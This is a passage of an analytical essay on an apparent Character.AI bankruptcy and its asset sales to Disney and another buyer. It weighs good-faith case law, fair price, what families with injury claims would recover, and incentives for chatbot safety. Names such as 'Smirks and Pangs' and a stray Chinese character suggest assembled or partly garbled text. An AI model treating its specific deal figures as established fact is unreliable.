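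Disney influenced the form of the bankruptcy. By the time Character.AI filed, it had signed the September contracts and depended on staff Disney had lent it. The company evidently filed partly to carry out a deal it had already made.

The filing helped Disney as well, because a private contract could not have protected it from later challenges by creditors and families.

None of this is unusual for a company that files with a stalking horse bidder. The September talks with another party are more worrying, because an ordinary exclusivity promise would have ended them. If that party was offering to buy the whole business with its staff, creditors may have lost a better deal before a judge could review it. If it wanted only the platform, or was offering very little, they probably lost nothing. Dunayer could easily explain at the hearing what the other party was offering.

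### The chief executive's job in *Abbotts Dairies*

In *Abbotts Dairies*, the Third Circuit's case on good-faith buyers, the seller was a Pennsylvania dairy company that filed for Chapter 11 in 1984. It immediately asked for emergency approval of an interim agreement with the buyer that had offered its chief executive a job. Cumberland Farms, a competitor that also wanted the assets, accused the two of colluding.

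The appeals court did not decide whether they had. It worried that the interim agreement had discouraged other bidders, and that the parties might have created the emergency themselves. A buyer fails the good-faith test if it commits fraud, colludes with other bidders or with whoever is running the sale, or tries to take grossly unfair advantage of other bidders.

Disney's deal resembles this one in some uncomfortable ways. Disney hired the chief executive, and it signed its main contracts with the company on the day his appointment became public. Disney also had a head start on any rival because it had the engineers.

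But Anand had left before the bankruptcy, and Adams was in charge when the company asked for bids. Rivals had six weeks to make an offer, whereas the dairy company had asked for approval almost at once. The court papers disclose the September contracts, and creditors were told about the releases in the rewritten sale notice. Nobody bid for Disney's package, but two companies bid for the platform, so Disney's early involvement did not scare off every bidder.

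The case would look much more like *Abbotts Dairies* if Anand spent August and September negotiating his own job at Disney along with the company's contracts, but much less so if directors with no interest in a Disney job ran the talks. The judge can find out by asking when Disney first discussed the job with Anand, who represented Character.AI after that, and who approved the release he received.

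If the judge found bad faith, he could refuse the sale, and Disney would lose the protection that good-faith buyers have on appeal. A finding of bad faith alone would not make Disney liable for a child's injuries.

### Financial distress in *LTL Management*

Critics could also attack the bankruptcy itself. The Third Circuit requires a company to file for Chapter 11 in good faith, and it explained that requirement in *LTL Management* (2023), a case about Johnson & Johnson's talc powder.

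Johnson & Johnson faced more than 38,000 lawsuits from people who blamed its talc powder for their cancer. In October 2021 it moved those liabilities into a new subsidiary, LTL Management, which filed for bankruptcy two days after it was created. The other Johnson & Johnson companies kept operating as usual. Under a funding agreement, LTL could draw at least $61.5 billion from Johnson & Johnson and its consumer business to pay talc claims.

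The Third Circuit ordered the case dismissed. It held that a company must be in financial distress to file for bankruptcy in good faith, and that LTL had access to too much money to be in distress. A company need not be insolvent or out of cash, but its trouble must be real and fairly close. Fear of what juries might award years later is not enough.

Unlike LTL, which existed only to deal with lawsuits, Character.AI would have lost money even if nobody had sued. It was losing about a seventh of its cash every month, and no rich parent company had promised to pay its debts. One purpose of Chapter 11 is also to save a business that might survive under a new owner, as the platform may.

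Critics can point to the $59.4 million Character.AI had in the bank. In *Integrated Telecom Express* (2004), the Third Circuit ordered the dismissal of a bankruptcy case filed by a failed technology company with more than $100 million in cash. The company could pay its debts and had filed mainly to reduce what it owed its landlord. Character.AI would resemble that company a little more if its debts turned out to be near the bottom of the $50 million to $100 million range it gave the court and few families had valid claims.

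Even then, Character.AI would differ from Integrated Telecom because it was losing money on its operations. Integrated Telecom had stopped doing business, so it could keep its cash while it dealt with creditors. Character.AI could have done that only by closing the platform, which would have meant giving up the $24.7 million in cash that Smirks and Pangs later offered.

Dismissing the bankruptcy case might not help the families much. They could sue Character.AI again, but whoever won first could take most of the money, and the company would keep losing cash while the suits went on. Disney would keep the staff and could try to buy the licence privately. Disney would lose the court order protecting it from successor claims, but that would matter mainly to a family with a good case against Disney.

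### Does the sale get around *Purdue Pharma*?

Critics could also call Disney's proposed injunction a back door to the releases that the Supreme Court forbade in *Purdue Pharma*.

A court rejected a similar argument in November 2024, in an unrelated case described by the law firm DLA Piper (2025). The bankrupt organisation had made settlements that included a sale of insurance policies. An objector argued that the settlements contained the kind of releases that *Purdue* forbids. The court allowed the sale free of other people's interests in the policies, and held that the insurers and purchasers were entitled to protection from third-party claims as good-faith buyers.

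That reasoning works best when the claim is closely connected with the thing sold. For example, a person hoping to collect from an insurance policy has an obvious interest in what happens to the policy. The reasoning works less well for someone who says a Disney employee caused an injury while on loan to Character.AI.

An older decision supports the critics. In *Braniff Airways* (1983), the federal appeals court that covers Texas rejected the terms of a deal to sell a bankrupt airline's assets. The deal required everyone involved to release claims against the airline, its secured creditors and its officers. The court held that the power to sell property did not extend to such releases.

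Judge Shannon does not have to follow either decision, but *Braniff* would support removing Disney's own conduct from the injunction.

### Was $20 million too little?

Siegler contrasts Disney's $20 million with the $2.7 billion that Google paid in 2024. But Google was mainly paying to buy out shareholders and get Noam Shazeer back, and the licence was a small part of why it made the deal.

The company's $1 billion valuation in 2023 is also a poor guide to the value of a non-exclusive licence three years later. Investors betting on future growth paid $150 million in 2023 for about 15 per cent of the company, and the valuation assumes that all the other shares were worth as much as theirs.

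The platform sale is a better guide because it happened in the same month and involved much of the same technology. Smirks and Pangs offered $24.7 million in cash to own the code, the models, the brand and the app. Disney would pay 81 per cent of that for the company claims, the releases and only permission to use some of the technology, which seems like a lot.

However, Disney's licence and its hiring probably both reduced the platform's price, so the low price is weak evidence that Disney paid enough.

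Critics can also point to Disney's $180 million staff budget, nine times its bid. Most of that is pay for future work, but a buyer that negotiates with a company and its managers at the same time can move money from one to the other.

Suppose Disney was willing to pay $50 million, on top of normal wages, for the team and the licence together. It could pay it all to the company, and the creditors would receive it. Or it could pay the company $20 million and offer the staff $30 million in bonuses. Both would cost Disney the same, but managers who expected to move to Disney would have a reason to prefer the second. The retention bonuses 杨 reported total $30 million. But Disney also had a good reason to offer them, since it wanted people to stay, so the figure alone does not show that anyone shortchanged the creditors.

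In *Abbotts Dairies*, the Third Circuit noted that courts have traditionally accepted 75 per cent of an asset's appraised value as a fair price in a bankruptcy sale. It added that an auction may also be enough to show that the price was fair. Nobody appears to have bid against Disney, so an independent appraisal of the licence would be better evidence of a fair price here.

An appraiser would also have to value the claims that Character.AI is giving up or selling to Disney. If they were worth $15 million, Disney would be paying only $5 million for the technology, but if they were worth almost nothing, nearly all of the $20 million would be for the technology, which would be a much better price. The lack of a valuation for these claims is the biggest gap in the company's case on price, and a comparison with the platform sale cannot provide one.

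The code would probably have brought in less in a shutdown, because software is hard to use without people who understand it, and those people already worked for Disney. So Disney could have let the company close and then made a low offer. It may have paid more because it wanted the technology quickly or wanted the court's protection. The $20 million is probably more than the creditors could have got from anyone else for the same licence.

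### Are the families worse off?

The answer depends on what would have happened without Disney's deal. The table below uses the earlier example, in which 28 families succeed with claims of $5 million each and all unsecured claims total $200 million. For a shutdown in October, it assumes $8.5 million for one more month of losses, $8 million for lawyers and other case costs, and the same $8 million for closing the company and paying priority debts.

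| What happens | Left for unsecured creditors | Payment per dollar of claim | Each family receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both sales close | $53.2 million | 26.6 cents | $1.33 million |
| Disney withdraws and the platform sale closes | $38.7 million | 19.4 cents | About $970,000 |
| The company shuts down in October and sells nothing | $34.9 million | 17.5 cents | About $870,000 |

These figures are rough. In a liquidation, a trustee might sell the code for something, which would help the families, but the company would owe more if closing early meant breaking long contracts. Still, the shutdown would have to go remarkably well to match the two sales.

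In the table, the two sales bring in $39.2 million of new cash, but creditors end up only $18.3 million better off than in a shutdown. Character.AI spent most of the difference keeping the platform open until the end of December while it looked for buyers.

A better alternative might have been to sell the whole business in the summer, before Disney hired the staff. To leave creditors as well off as they are now, the buyer would have had to pay about $44.7 million in cash, which is Disney's price plus the cash paid for the platform. That is not an enormous sum for a service with millions of users, but the company had been looking for such a buyer for a year and had received only one proposal, which was unusable.

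The families would probably have done best if Disney had bought the whole company and kept it running. Their claims would have stayed with the company, which would then have had a rich owner. Disney would not have had to pay the claims from its own money, but it might well have settled them because it cares a great deal about its reputation with parents. In the example, paying every family in full would cost $140 million.

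A share purchase would not have helped the families if Disney had refused to put in more money. Disney would have paid the shareholders, and the families would have been left with claims against a subsidiary that was still losing $8 million to $9 million a month and might have filed for bankruptcy the next year with no cash. A buyer that expected to pay $140 million for injuries that predated the sale would also have been unlikely to buy the shares.

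So the families are worse off than they would be with a generous owner, but better off than under the alternatives that seem to have been available. In return, they give up a chance to make Disney pay their remaining losses. If both sales close, the 28 families in the example still have about $103 million in unpaid losses, so each percentage point of that chance is worth about $1 million to them. If the sale order takes away a 5 per cent chance, it costs them about $5 million, while their share of the money Disney still has to pay is about $10 million.

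That looks like a reasonable trade if the chance is small and Disney would not have paid as much without the protection. It is a worse trade for a family that discovers the harm too late to claim from the estate, because that family may lose its chance to sue Disney and get none of the money.

### Do such sales make chatbots less safe?

Some critics worry more about the precedent than about these particular families. If a company can harm children, go bankrupt and sell its technology to a buyer that doesn't take on the lawsuits, other chatbot companies may see less reason to spend money on safety.

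The economist Steven Shavell argued in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986) that a company that cannot pay for all the harm it might cause will tend to take too little care, because it can lose only what it has. Suppose a startup worth $50 million could spend $5 million on safeguards that would cut the risk of causing $400 million of harm from 10 per cent to 5 per cent. The safeguards would prevent $20 million of harm on average. But the owners can never lose more than $50 million, so the lower risk is worth only $2.5 million to them. That is less than the safeguards cost, so they have no financial reason to buy them.

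Shareholders are paid only after injured families and all other creditors, so owners who expect large injury claims have little to gain from a free and clear sale, in which the buyer takes the technology without those claims.

Owners can escape this if they take their money out early. Character.AI's investors did so through Google's deal in August 2024, about two months before Megan Garcia filed her lawsuit. Investors who hope for that kind of exit have less reason to care about lawsuits filed afterwards. This criticism applies more to Google's deal than to Disney's, because far more money went to the owners in Google's.

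Siegler adds that Google "gutted the company" by taking some of its best people, which cannot have helped it deal with child safety problems. But he accepts that those problems began before the deal.

Managers and engineers have different incentives from investors. Most of Character.AI's managers and engineers moved to jobs at a much larger company, so an engineer elsewhere might conclude that working on an unsafe product does little damage to a career. But punishing the whole staff would be harsh, since some of them built the safety tools that Disney reportedly wanted.

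Large companies might also learn to let startups take the risks and then buy whatever technology survives. Disney is an odd example because it had no part in building Character.AI and had complained about the chatbots a year before its bid. A company that pays for a startup's research, shapes the product and buys the code after the startup collapses would deserve more suspicion than Disney.

The case for allowing these sales is that harsher rules could leave victims with less. In a 1984 *Virginia Law Review* article on successor liability, the legal scholar Mark Roe argued that a buyer who expects to inherit unknown injury claims may refuse to buy a business as a whole. The company may then have to sell the business in pieces, even though it was worth more intact. Dunayer's evidence that the lawsuits deterred buyers fits this argument.

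But a sale can also keep a harmful service going, and the states say that Character.AI's service appears to violate consumer protection law. Maryland's attorney general, Anthony Brown, complained that the company was offering children's conversations to the highest bidder "without instituting meaningful safeguards", according to Giella. The company has since left under-18s' accounts out of the sale, and Smirks and Pangs has promised to maintain its safety standards, according to *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction*. Creditors would still be paid if Smirks and Pangs broke that promise.

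This objection is weaker against Disney's part of the deal. Disney is not keeping the old chatbots running, and the technology would go to a company with enough money to pay for any harm it caused. If Disney uses the safety tools in its own products, the sale might prevent some injuries.

Character.AI's history suggests that lawsuits affect how companies behave, though often too late. The company ended open-ended chats for under-18s a year after Garcia sued, while more cases were pending, and called its changes "extraordinary steps". Regulators were also pressing it at the time, so the lawsuits may not have been the only reason. According to Bot Mutiny, the states allege that the company had marketed the platform as harmless "despite knowing that its chatbots posed serious safety risks". If that is true, the threat of being sued was not enough to deter the company while it was growing.

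Blocking sales like Disney's would not fix this, because a company with no money cannot pay its victims whether or not it sells its code. Lawmakers could instead require companies that run companion chatbots to carry a minimum amount of liability insurance, as most states do for drivers. Families could then collect from an insurer even if the company failed, and a company with poor safeguards would pay higher premiums. Those premiums would be hard to set, because insurers have no jury verdicts against Character.AI from which to estimate the damages for a chatbot's harm to a child.
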